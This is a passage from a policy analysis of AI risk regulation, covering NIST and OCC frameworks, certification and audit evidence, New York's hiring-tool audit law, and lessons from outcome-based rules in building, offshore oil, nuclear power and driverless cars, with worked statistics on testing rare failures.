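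Regulators can make voluntary guidance firmer in practice without rewriting it. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026) predicts that NIST's voluntary draft profile on AI and cybersecurity could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. Law firms have some interest in clients taking new documents seriously, and the prediction is about the profile, not the AI Risk Management Framework, but the reasoning applies to both. After an accident, a lawyer looking for evidence of carelessness will naturally compare what the company did with what NIST recommended, and it is easier to point to a missing document than to prove that a tool was riskier than it should have been.

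The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the US, has published a somewhat better framework for examining how banks use AI. Its sixteen components, which include human oversight, testing and documentation, could easily become a checklist, but OCC (2026) advises examiners to use judgement. It also suggests that a bank's safeguards could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure increase. A simple program that can move money may need more safeguards than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal memos. Under the framework, examiners also look for evidence that safeguards continue to work.

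This approach rewards a bank for limiting what an AI system can do, which is often the cheapest way to lower risk. It gives less credit for a low measured error rate, because the classification is based on the possible consequences, the authority the bank gives the system and how much humans oversee it. The OCC also says that its framework does not require a bank to add up its AI risks. A bank could therefore show that each of its fifty AI systems was under control without knowing how much risk they posed together.

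A legislature can give companies a stronger reason to follow a framework by making compliance a defence in court. If the defence required only written policies and a completed mapping table, the makers of tools A and B would get the same protection. If it required proof that the company met Measure 2.6, the court would at least have to examine the residual risk. Tool A's maker could still rely on its own tolerance of 100 harms, though, unless the law also required that tolerance to be reasonable.

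Buyers could do something similar now. Since the NIST framework already calls for a stated tolerance and a measured residual risk, a hospital could ask for both figures and the tests behind them instead of asking "Do you follow the framework?" Tool A's maker would have to write down 100 and 90, and tool B's 40 and 45. The comparison works only if the two companies count harms in the same way, and NIST's latest work on testing may not make that easier. The American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes an August draft that helps organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. A company should learn more about its own tool from a test designed around triage than from a generic one, but a hospital choosing between three tools needs results from the same test for all three.

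## Whether certification and required audits reduce harm

A hospital that prefers certified suppliers, or a regulator that inspects them less often, assumes that certified companies cause less harm. ISO/IEC 42001 is so new that any effect on harm has had little time to appear. Researchers have compared the injury records of companies that adopted much older standards, for workplace safety and quality, with those of companies that did not, and the results are better than critics of paperwork might expect. A New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools has a much worse record.

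### Injuries at certified workplaces

OHSAS 18001, the predecessor of ISO 45001, was a standard for managing occupational health and safety. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it required companies to have certain procedures but did not set a limit on harm. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces. They found that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones (a *selection effect*). Certification then reduced injuries and illnesses by an estimated 20% overall, and by an estimated 24% for cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work.

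To separate the two effects, Viswanathan and colleagues matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how their injuries changed over time. Suppose injuries fell from 10 a year to 7.2 at the certified workplaces and from 10 to 9 at their matches. Without certification, the certified workplaces would presumably also have had 9, so the method would attribute a 20% fall to certification. The method can't fully rule out other explanations. If a factory hired a better safety manager the same year it sought certification, some of the fall would be due to the manager.

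A buyer who chooses a certified supplier benefits both from what certification does and from the tendency of safer workplaces to volunteer for it, but a regulator that makes certification compulsory gets only the first benefit. Suppose the average workplace has 10 injuries a year, the ones that volunteer for certification start with 8, and certification cuts those to 6.4. The buyer gets a supplier with 36% fewer injuries than average. Requiring every workplace to be certified would cut injuries by at most 20%, the reduction among volunteers, and probably by less, since a company that never wanted the system is likely to put less effort into it. This matters for the EU AI Act, which makes quality management systems compulsory.

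*OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) also found that safety improved after certification, among 211 US-listed manufacturers. The gains were larger where operations were complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a fault in one step quickly affects the next. One plausible reason is that written procedures help most when nobody can see the whole operation. Across six Iranian companies, three of them certified to the same standard, certification had no clear effect on injuries, but a sample that small could easily miss a 20% fall.

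The results for ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, are weaker. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) examined a matched sample of nearly 1,000 California companies. Those that adopted the standard were far less likely to go out of business, and the survivors grew faster in sales and employment. Their injury rates fell only slightly, and their total injury costs did not fall. ISO 9001 is about the quality of what a company sells, so a large effect on staff safety would be surprising.

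Together, the studies suggest that a management system mainly improves whatever managers use it to improve. A company that used ISO/IEC 42001 to find and correct dangerous rankings in its triage tool might well harm fewer patients. If it used the standard to avoid bad publicity, it might do that without making patients any safer.

Certification may also do less to reduce harm in AI than in factories. A factory owner soon learns that a worker has lost a finger, and usually pays for the injury, while the triage company may never hear about a patient who waited too long. This also makes certification harder to study, because a comparison like that of Viswanathan and colleagues would need to count harms the same way at certified and uncertified companies.

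ISHN's *Study* (2012), an article in a safety trade magazine, reports on research by Levine, Toffel and Johnson into workplace inspections that California assigned at random. Random assignment removes the selection effect, because safer workplaces could not volunteer. The researchers concluded that the inspections made workers safer without destroying jobs. Many of the rules that such inspectors enforce require a particular safeguard, such as a guard on a machine. The finding therefore supports checking safeguards on site, where an inspector can see whether they are in place.

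### When the certificate and the practice differ

An average effect can hide large differences between companies with the same certificate. Research on individual facilities found that those certified under ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management, did not as a group perform significantly better on the environment than uncertified ones. Only those that had implemented the standard well performed better. A regulator who knew only that a plant was certified would therefore have known almost nothing about its pollution. The regulator also needed to know how well the plant had implemented the standard, which people assume they can learn from the certificate.

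The theory of *symbolic compliance* offers an explanation. A law often states a duty in general terms, such as managing risk or protecting privacy, and companies respond with visible measures such as a policy, a responsible officer or a training course. Regulators and courts need a way to recognise compliance, so they come to accept these measures as evidence of it, and other companies copy them. Eventually, a company can fulfil the duty in practice by having the policy and the officer. It could appoint a privacy officer and complete an impact assessment for every product while collecting as much personal data as before. This can happen without anyone lying, and many of the people involved may be sincere.

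Audits can make the problem worse by drawing a company's effort into paperwork. An auditor mostly reviews the company's own checks, and the company learns what auditors look for. A completed form about a wrong ranking leaves a record, but a nurse's remark in the corridor that the tool seems bad at spotting sepsis does not. If the company concentrates on the forms, its files can improve every year while the tool stays the same. The same problem occurred on a smaller scale at the chemical plants where closed valves had tags certifying that they were open.

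The fall in injuries under OHSAS 18001 is good evidence that procedures can be useful, and the theory doesn't imply otherwise. A gap between paperwork and practice is most worrying where outsiders can't observe the harm and the company doesn't suffer the consequences, since nothing then forces the company to close the gap.

### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits of AI tools used in hiring and promotion. Employers may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The department began enforcing the law in July 2023.

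The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. Its main result is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists the employer's duties, and none of them requires a minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it would risk a lawsuit under other laws.

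The New York audit is also narrow. It does not cover age, but Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a tutoring company that settled a suit in which a federal agency accused it of using software to reject women over 55 and men over 60. In another case, a reporter answered an AI interview app's questions entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for English. A tool this inaccurate could still pass men and women of every race at the same rate, which would give it a perfect impact ratio.

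*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that student investigators checked 391 employers for compliance with the law and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The 373 without audit reports had not necessarily broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them. As DLA Piper explains, the law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer that tells recruiters to treat the score as one factor among several can therefore conclude that it needs no audit. Outsiders can't tell that employer from one that is ignoring the law, and the paper's title refers to this uncertainty.

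Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in US discrimination cases. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results could have dropped the tool or decided that the law did not apply to them. In the latter case, the public would never see the result. That would be a selection effect like the one in the injury data, except that nobody outside the companies has the information to correct for it.

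The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had reviewed 32 published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Even a document check, which is supposed to be a cheap and reliable kind of inspection, gave very different results depending on who did it.

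The employers' postings and the Comptroller's findings are evidence about compliance, but they don't show whether hiring became fairer. They are also a poor test of what a well-enforced audit law could achieve, because a penalty of up to $1,500 per violation per day is little threat if regulators don't receive complaints and reviewers miss most of the problems.

Enforcement may now be improving. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. The city should learn much more from a demonstration than from a posted summary. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes a more aggressive commissioner, a larger budget and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Even with better enforcement,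 the city would have to change its rules to add the missing acceptance criterion and to stop employers from deciding for themselves that the law doesn't cover them.

### When compliance costs almost nothing

Until recently, companies had to pay people to write their compliance policies and assessments. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) argues that AI will increasingly do this work cheaply. It cites an estimate that the average US firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. AI agents could follow changes in the law, turn them into internal procedures, file reports and correspond with regulators. They could also do some of the safety work, such as attacking another AI system to find its weaknesses. Some costs would remain, because a rule may require human judgement, physical security or a fixed waiting period.

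O'Keefe and Frazier focus mainly on when to regulate, and propose that some rules take effect only once AI can automate compliance with them. In their example, a law on exporting dangerous models would start after the government found a tool that could identify those models with error rates of at most 1%, for no more than $10,000 per model. This would protect small firms from high costs, but they acknowledge that the danger might arrive before such a tool exists.

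They also suggest that companies which properly use an approved compliance system could get fewer inspections or be presumed to have followed the rules. A company that manipulated the system or gave it misleading information would lose this protection. Regulators would also need to be confident that such systems achieve the desired safety results in real use. This last condition is essential because without it, the company would be rewarded for buying one more safeguard.

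O'Keefe and Frazier's forecast implies that regulators will learn less from many documents once they are almost free to produce, though this is an inference, and O'Keefe and Frazier don't discuss the question. Suppose half of all triage companies are careful, and that 90% of the careful ones but only 30% of the careless ones would write a convincing risk assessment by hand. A regulator who reads a convincing assessment can then be 75% sure that the company is careful. If AI lets 99% of both groups produce one, the figure drops to 50%, the same as before the regulator read the assessment.

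A cheap test can still be informative, as a blood test is, because its result depends on the blood. Similarly, running a triage tool on cases the regulator chose could cost very little and still distinguish tool A from tool B. But a company's description of how it reviews errors depends mostly on the skill of the person or AI that wrote it. As AI gets better at writing policies and assessments, regulators should therefore give them less weight and give more to evidence that would be different if the tool were worse, such as test results they can reproduce and logs that someone can compare with the hospital's own records.

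Documents that take little effort to produce could still reduce harm in other ways. An AI system that analysed the triage tool's hazards might notice that two checks depend on the same blood pressure cuff, which an employee filling in a form might miss. This helps patients if an engineer reads the analysis and adds a second sensor. If nobody reads it, the company loses the main benefit of a management-based rule, which is that planning makes people think about what could go wrong. A written commitment also remains useful however little effort it took, because a company that stated a limit of 100 harms will find it hard to deny that limit later.

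Regulators can use AI too, and O'Keefe and Frazier expect them to. An authority that couldn't read 500 risk assessments itself could have software read them all and flag the ones that contradict the companies' incident reports. But if the same company's AI wrote both the assessment and the incident report, the two will probably agree. The authority will then need information from the hospital to check whether either is true.

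## How outcome-based rules worked in buildings, offshore oil, nuclear power and driverless cars

A regulator can learn more from test results and hospital records than from a well-written policy, but a rule based on results won't necessarily make people safer. Such rules have had mixed success in other industries. After New Zealand stopped telling builders how to keep the rain out, tens of thousands of homes rotted. Britain's offshore oil platforms have had no repeat of their worst disaster since the government dropped much of its detailed rulebook, although the new rules may not be the only reason. American nuclear plants can get permission to weaken a safeguard by calculating that risk will barely rise, but at one plant such a calculation left out the real danger. California took Waymo's driverless cars off its freeways even though they injure far fewer people than human drivers do.

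### New Zealand's leaking homes

Until the early 1990s, New Zealand's building rules specified materials and methods. According to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*, the country replaced them with the Building Act 1991 and a performance-based code, which came into force on 1 January 1993. The aim was to make the industry more innovative and efficient. The new code required "adequate" resistance to water from outside. A builder could follow an officially approved method, or persuade the local council or a private certifier that another method would work.

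Many of the houses that followed had plaster-like cladding with no drainage gap behind it, and narrow eaves or none. From the late 1990s, many also had untreated pine frames. Water got in at the joints, stayed there, and rotted the frames.

Estimates of the damage vary widely. *Building*, a British trade magazine, put the number of affected homes at 89,000, a quarter of all new homes built between 1992 and 2002. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, cite an estimate by PricewaterhouseCoopers of NZ$11.3 billion in financial liability. *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience* treats this as the lowest figure, equal to about 6% of New Zealand's annual GDP. Its highest figure, NZ$33 billion, assumes 110,000 homes at an average of NZ$300,000 each.

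"Adequate" was a poor acceptance criterion because nobody could check it in time. An inspector at a half-finished house can see whether the wall has a drainage gap, but not whether the frame will still be dry in eight years. Under Coglianese and Lazer's scheme, regulators should use prescriptive or management-based rules when harm is this hard to measure.

The late measurement mattered more because many developers had set up a company for a single project and closed it when they sold the last house. Those companies were no longer there to pay when the walls failed, and owners often ended up suing the council that had approved the work. Peter May, a political scientist who studied the episode in 2003, concluded that the new system had too little accountability. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* adds that insurance and the law on damages failed to identify and price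 the main causes of the leaks. It also describes weak feedback from the local authorities that applied the code, so experience in one town did little to help the next.

Zuccollo and Hensen write that many people see the crisis as a canonical example of how not to introduce outcome-based rules. That seems fair, but the old rules might not have prevented the leaks. An official standard allowed the untreated timber, so a builder who followed the approved method could still produce a house that rotted. New cladding styles in a wet climate would have made leaks hard to prevent under any rules, and thousands of apartments in Vancouver leaked in the same period under a more prescriptive code.

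In extracts that Laxon edited for the *New Zealand Herald*, Don Hunn, who led the official investigation, called the 1991 Act a product of the laissez-faire thinking of its time. According to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, the regime that replaced it in 2004 was more conservative but still performance-based. The approved method for cladding is now a prescriptive rule that becomes stricter as the risk rises. It gives a design points for risky features, such as narrow eaves or a windy site, and requires a drainage gap if the score is too high.

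### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British part of the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Workers had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate that was not leak-tight. The night shift started the pump without knowing this. The platform had a permit system to prevent this kind of mistake. It also had fire pumps to spray sea water, but the crew had switched them to manual to protect divers, and nobody could reach them through the smoke and flames. An inspector counting safeguards could have counted both the permit system and the fire pumps, although neither protected the crew that night.

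Until then, the Department of Energy had enforced detailed rules about offshore equipment and procedures while also promoting oil production. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations in his 1990 report. He wanted a separate regulator to enforce rules that set goals, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) was given the job.

Regulations from 1992 require an offshore operator to write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an installation is safe enough for its intended use. The operator must identify what could cause a major accident and show that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. It can't operate unless HSE accepts the safety case. HSE also used at least one numerical criterion, which was that fire or explosion should be expected to disable the crew's refuge no more than once in 1,000 years.

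A safety case therefore combines an outcome-based test with a management-based duty to analyse the hazards. Article 9 is the closest equivalent in the EU AI Act, but a provider that assesses its own triage product doesn't need anyone else to accept its reasoning.

No British platform has had a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since, and reported leaks of oil and gas, which are often the first stage of an explosion, have fallen considerably. But it is hard to tell how much of this is due to safety cases. Disasters of this size are so rare that their absence proves little. If they happened on average once every 25 years and nothing had improved, there would be a 22% chance of going 38 years without one.

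Leaks are more common, so they make better evidence, but HSE's database of them only begins in October 1992. Cullen had recommended it because the industry lacked one, so nobody can make a good comparison with the years before the disaster. In 1989 the government also required emergency shut-off valves on the pipelines to platforms, a prescriptive rule that might explain part of the improvement. Oil production peaked in 1999, and less activity means fewer chances for a leak. After Piper Alpha, executives also had reason to spend more on safety whatever the law required.

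Given the offshore record, safety cases may have helped a great deal or only a little. The record does show that an industry can give up much of its detailed rulebook without an obvious increase in accidents, provided that a specialist regulator reads the companies' safety cases.

### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a British Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably reached a hot air duct. The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet over the preceding years.

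Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that a careful safety case would have found the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a paper exercise. BAE Systems handed over its part with about 40% of the hazards still "open" and 30% "unclassified". QinetiQ, the project's independent adviser, did not stop the ministry from accepting the work.

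The safety case should have been an argument that could turn out to be wrong, but its writers started with their conclusion and looked for documents to support it. A triage company could do the same by starting from "no hospital has reported a death" and writing its risk assessment to fit.

Haddon-Cave proposed renaming the safety case a "risk case", to remind its writers what to look for, and wanted it to be short enough to use. He also criticised the lack of an independent regulator. The ministry owned and flew the aircraft and decided whether they were safe, whereas HSE neither runs oil platforms nor profits from them. The ministry set up a separate aviation authority the following year. Haddon-Cave's findings show that requiring an argument about results can produce as much empty paperwork as requiring a checklist, though they don't show that safety cases fail in general.

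### Judging changes to nuclear reactors

The rules for American nuclear reactors traditionally listed accidents that a plant had to withstand and the equipment it needed to do so. In 1995 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided to make more use of *probabilistic risk assessment*, which estimates how often different sequences of failures would lead to an accident. Since 1998, plants have been able to use these estimates to justify changes to their licences, such as testing a backup pump less often. The NRC's current guidance on such changes is Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018).

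The guide uses two measures. *Core damage frequency* is how often an accident is expected to damage the reactor's core. *Large early release frequency* is how often radioactive material is expected to escape before people nearby can be protected. The plant's owner calculates how much a proposed change would raise each figure, and the proposal has to meet both sets of limits. Figures in the table are per reactor per year.

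| Increase in core damage frequency | Increase in large early release frequency | What the NRC normally does |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Less than 1 in 10,000,000 | Considers the change, even without a figure for the plant's total risk |
| From 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | From 1 in 10,000,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for releases |
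| More than 1 in 100,000 | More than 1 in 1,000,000 | Does not consider it |

A change that clearly lowers a figure passes the guide's test for that figure. The NRC describes the boundaries as indicative and examines a proposal more closely the nearer it comes to a boundary.

Regulatory Guide 1.174 is the clearest example in this comparison of judging a safeguard by its effect on risk. It lets a plant drop a requirement that contributes almost nothing to safety, which a rule that counted safeguards would not allow. The guide also avoids the baseline problem that favoured triage tool B, because it covers the plant's total risk as well as the change in risk. The NRC expects plants to track the cumulative effect of their changes.

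But the calculation is only one of five principles. The change must also comply with existing regulations (unless the owner asks for an exemption), keep sufficient safety margins, include monitoring of its effects, and preserve *defence in depth*. Defence in depth means having several layers of protection: preventing accidents, protecting the core if one starts, containing the radioactive material if the core is damaged, and still being able to shelter or evacuate the public. An owner can't justify letting the containment building deteriorate by showing that core damage is very unlikely. Owners also shouldn't rely too heavily on procedures and inspections to make up for weaker equipment.

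The guide also limits how owners can trade one risk for another. An owner may combine several changes so that reductions in risk offset increases, but shouldn't accept more risk from a fairly likely event, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, in exchange for less risk from an unlikely one, such as an earthquake. The NRC acknowledges that it could have designed a more generous system, but says it chose this one because of uncertainty. In particular, defence in depth protects against failures that are missing from the calculation because nobody has thought of them.

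### The hole at Davis-Besse

Soon after the guide's introduction, one plant found cracks in the tubes that pass through its reactor's lid. In 2001, the NRC asked similar plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year or justify not doing so. FirstEnergy, the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until a planned shutdown in March 2002. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, describes how NRC staff used the guidance for licence changes to decide whether to allow this, although it wasn't meant for shutdowns. In September they concluded that the plant failed four of the five principles. The agency prepared an order to close the plant, but then accepted a compromise shutdown date in February.

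When the plant shut down, workers found a hole the size of a pineapple in the reactor's lid. Acid from the cooling water had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining not designed to hold the pressure. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

According to GAO, the NRC had calculated an increase in core damage frequency of about 1 in 18,500 per year, more than five times the guide's upper limit. Even that estimate was too low, mainly because it left out corrosion, and it had no margin of error. The NRC (2004) disputed GAO's figure and maintained that the risk had been consistent with its guidance. But the NRC later estimated that the plant's combined problems had created a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage in the year before the discovery, roughly a hundred times the figure GAO attributed to the original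 calculation.

The failure was partly one of measurement. French plants had found this kind of corrosion in the previous decade, so it was foreseeable, but a model's risk total leaves out any hazard that nobody enters. The broader principles worked better than the number in this case. They led staff to warn that they couldn't be sure about the margins or the layers of protection without an inspection, but managers overruled them.

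GAO also found that the NRC had considered FirstEnergy a good performer, and had therefore carried out fewer inspections and asked fewer questions while the hole was growing. Rewarding low-risk AI companies with lighter inspection creates the same problem, because it removes inspections that would show whether those companies are still low-risk.

Average core damage frequency at US plants has nevertheless fallen a lot since the early 1990s. EPRI, the power industry's research institute, partly credits decisions based on risk estimates. Slides from the NRC say only that the improvement could be due to such initiatives. The slides cover accidents that begin inside the plant, and exclude earthquakes and floods. They also mention better modelling tools, so some of the fall may reflect changes in the estimates rather than less danger. Core damage frequency is also a prediction that nobody can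 check against a count of real accidents.

### Letting plants approve their own changes

The rules may soon become more flexible. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations, and in July 2026 the agency proposed a large set of changes in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. Plants can already make some changes without asking the NRC, if the changes increase risk no more than minimally. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* explains that the proposal would let plants use calculated risk to show that a change meets this limit.

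The NRC's independent advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2026), gave the limits in a letter that month, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. A plant could approve a change itself only if the change raised core damage frequency by less than 1 in 2,000,000 per year and large early release frequency by less than 1 in 20,000,000 per year. The plant's total risk would have to stay below the totals in the table above, and the owner would still have to preserve defence in depth and safety margins.

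The committee supported the proposal but noted that the draft guidance, though detailed about the calculation, asks for little more than documentation and justification of how the plant maintains defence in depth and safety margins. NRC staff currently check the plant's judgement on these when they review an application, and the committee recommended that early inspections concentrate on it. Without such inspections, the numerical part of the test would remain strict, but the rest could become paperwork, as it did with the Nimrod.

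The proposal was apparently still pending on 22 October, when the NRC described a different rule, on the use of test data from government reactor projects, as the first major reactor change it had finalised under the president's order (statement reproduced in *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026).

### Safer than which driver?

Road safety law has long relied on licensing drivers and prescribing equipment such as brakes and lights. Regulators cannot use either to judge whether a self-driving car is safe, so governments have looked for a test based on results.

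In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German government proposed that authorities should license automated driving only if it promised less harm than human driving, a condition the commission called a "positive balance of risks". This is net risk reduction with human drivers as the shared baseline. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is stricter. It requires the government to write safety principles intended to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and to make the roads safer overall. Human drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a car could be safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful one.

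The British Act also makes a company responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. The person in the driving seat generally can't be prosecuted for what the car does while it is driving itself. A similar rule would have helped New Zealand's homeowners, at least if the responsible company had been required to stay in business.

Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, has the largest record of results. Waymo estimates that over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had in comparable conditions. Waymo did the comparison itself, but an 82% difference is too large to blame on small errors in the human baseline. The mileage is weaker evidence about deaths because they are so rare. No other AI product discussed here has observed results of this quality. On injuries, Waymo would easily pass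 the German test, and probably the British one.

### A construction closure on Highway 101

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, one tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The DMV's main reason was that the cars kept driving into construction zones despite earlier corrective action. Waymo replied that the construction incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

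Waymo then stopped freeway rides elsewhere too. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that it had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas until then. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second halt of the year.

A supporter of net risk reduction might object that the DMV punished a company whose cars prevent injuries, and that more passengers may get hurt if they switch to ordinary taxis. But a good average safety record can hide a specific danger, as these invented figures show.

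| | Miles driven | Injury crashes with human drivers | Injury crashes with driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| City streets | 95 million | 380 | 57 |
| Freeways | 5 million | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 100 million | 385 | 67 |

Suppose driverless cars had 83% fewer injury crashes than human drivers overall but were twice as dangerous on freeways. Banning them from freeways would prevent five injury crashes and keep the benefit on city streets. The reports don't show that Waymo's cars are worse on freeways, but a regulator has to assess freeway safety separately because it can restrict freeway driving without restricting city driving.

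Suppose instead that the cars are safer than human drivers on freeways too, even with the fault. The DMV could still have a good reason to act. Waymo can presumably fix its software to recognise a closed lane, so the realistic choice is between driving with the fault now and driving without it a few months later. Britain's test of what is reasonably practicable would require the company to fix the fault however good the cars' average safety was. During those months, the ban loses whatever safety advantage the cars had on the freeway trips that people now make in other vehicles. That loss could be larger or smaller than the harm from a car driving into a road crew, and the DMV should try to estimate both.

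The lack of injuries doesn't settle the matter either. Nobody was hurt at Davis-Besse, but the NRC still classed the event as a significant warning because of what could have followed. Three cars in a closed work zone are a similar warning, and the people most at risk are road workers, who never chose to ride in a robotaxi. The problem also recurred after Waymo had tried to correct it, which suggests that the company had not found the cause.

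The DMV left the rest of Waymo's permit in place, so it gave some weight to the company's overall record. A good average should keep a product in use, but it shouldn't excuse a known fault that the company can repair. A regulator that acts on single incidents may respond to whichever failure makes the most striking video. Human drivers also enter construction zones, and regulators don't ban all human drivers as a result. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems. It would be fairer, and more useful to Waymo's engineers, if the DMV also stated a measurable condition for lifting it, such as the number of staged closures the cars must handle correctly.

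### The conditions for success

The case for net risk reduction assumes that outcome-based rules have done better in other fields, but the record only partly supports this. In *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, Coglianese (2017) argues that governments need to anticipate how such rules can fail, as well as their theoretical benefits. For example, companies can aim to pass the test rather than achieve the result, as Volkswagen did when it programmed cars to recognise an emissions test. In the longer article on which the essay is based, Coglianese advises regulators to examine the alternatives just as carefully and stresses how each type of rule will be enforced. Several of the systems covered in this section failed because of poor enforcement.

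Outcome-based rules seem to work when someone can measure the harm, or a good early sign of it, before much damage is done. They also need a regulator able to judge the evidence and willing to act on it, and someone who is held accountable for bad results.

| | Measurable in time? | Capable regulator? | Someone answerable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand homes | No, rot took years to appear | Councils and certifiers had little feedback | Often not, because the company had closed |
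| Offshore platforms | Leaks yes, disasters no | Yes, a separate specialist agency | Yes, the operator |
| Nimrod aircraft | Hazards, if anyone had looked properly | No independent one | Unclear among several organisations |
| Nuclear reactors | Only through a model | Usually, but not at Davis-Besse | Yes, the plant's owner |
| Driverless cars | Injuries yes, deaths only slowly | Yes, and able to restrict one type of road | Yes, the company |

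This judgement rests on a handful of cases that differ in many other ways. But the pattern makes sense, because each condition compensates for something a regulator loses when it stops telling companies what to do.

The triage tool meets these conditions less well than a robotaxi. Accountability is the easiest to meet because the EU AI Act makes a named provider responsible. National authorities could hire people who understand clinical tests, although few are likely to have many at the start. Measurement is the hardest, since a wrong ranking is much harder to notice than a car crash.

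## How the risk of a whole AI system can be measured

Regulators could measure the risk of a medical triage tool reasonably well, because it has one task and fails often enough to show a pattern across a few thousand patients. They can't yet do the same for the risk that a general-purpose model will help someone carry out a large cyberattack. Researchers estimate that risk by combining test scores with expert judgement, and their estimates can differ by a factor of ten.

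The EU's Code of Practice calls for developers of the most capable models to use "state of the art" risk modelling methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, finds no consensus on what those methods are. It also distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which includes the model, the tools it can use, the software around it and the interface. When AI is used in triage, the system that helps or harms patients also includes the nurse and the queue.

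### How many tests a rare failure needs

Suppose a triage tool makes a fatal error in a proportion *p* of cases, and each case is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* cases without a fatal error is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the tool has a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 cases with a clean record, so a clean record of that length proves little. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *p*, a tester needs so many cases that a tool failing at rate *p* would pass only 5% of the time. Solving for *n* gives:

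> n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), or about 3 ÷ p

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 3 billion |

Each failure makes the test longer. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,400 cases if the tool fails once and about 63,000 if it fails twice.

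The same arithmetic applies to deaths caused by driverless cars. Human drivers in the US cause roughly 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company needs about 270 million miles without a death. Waymo's cars have only now driven about that far, and that distance would be enough only if there had been no deaths.

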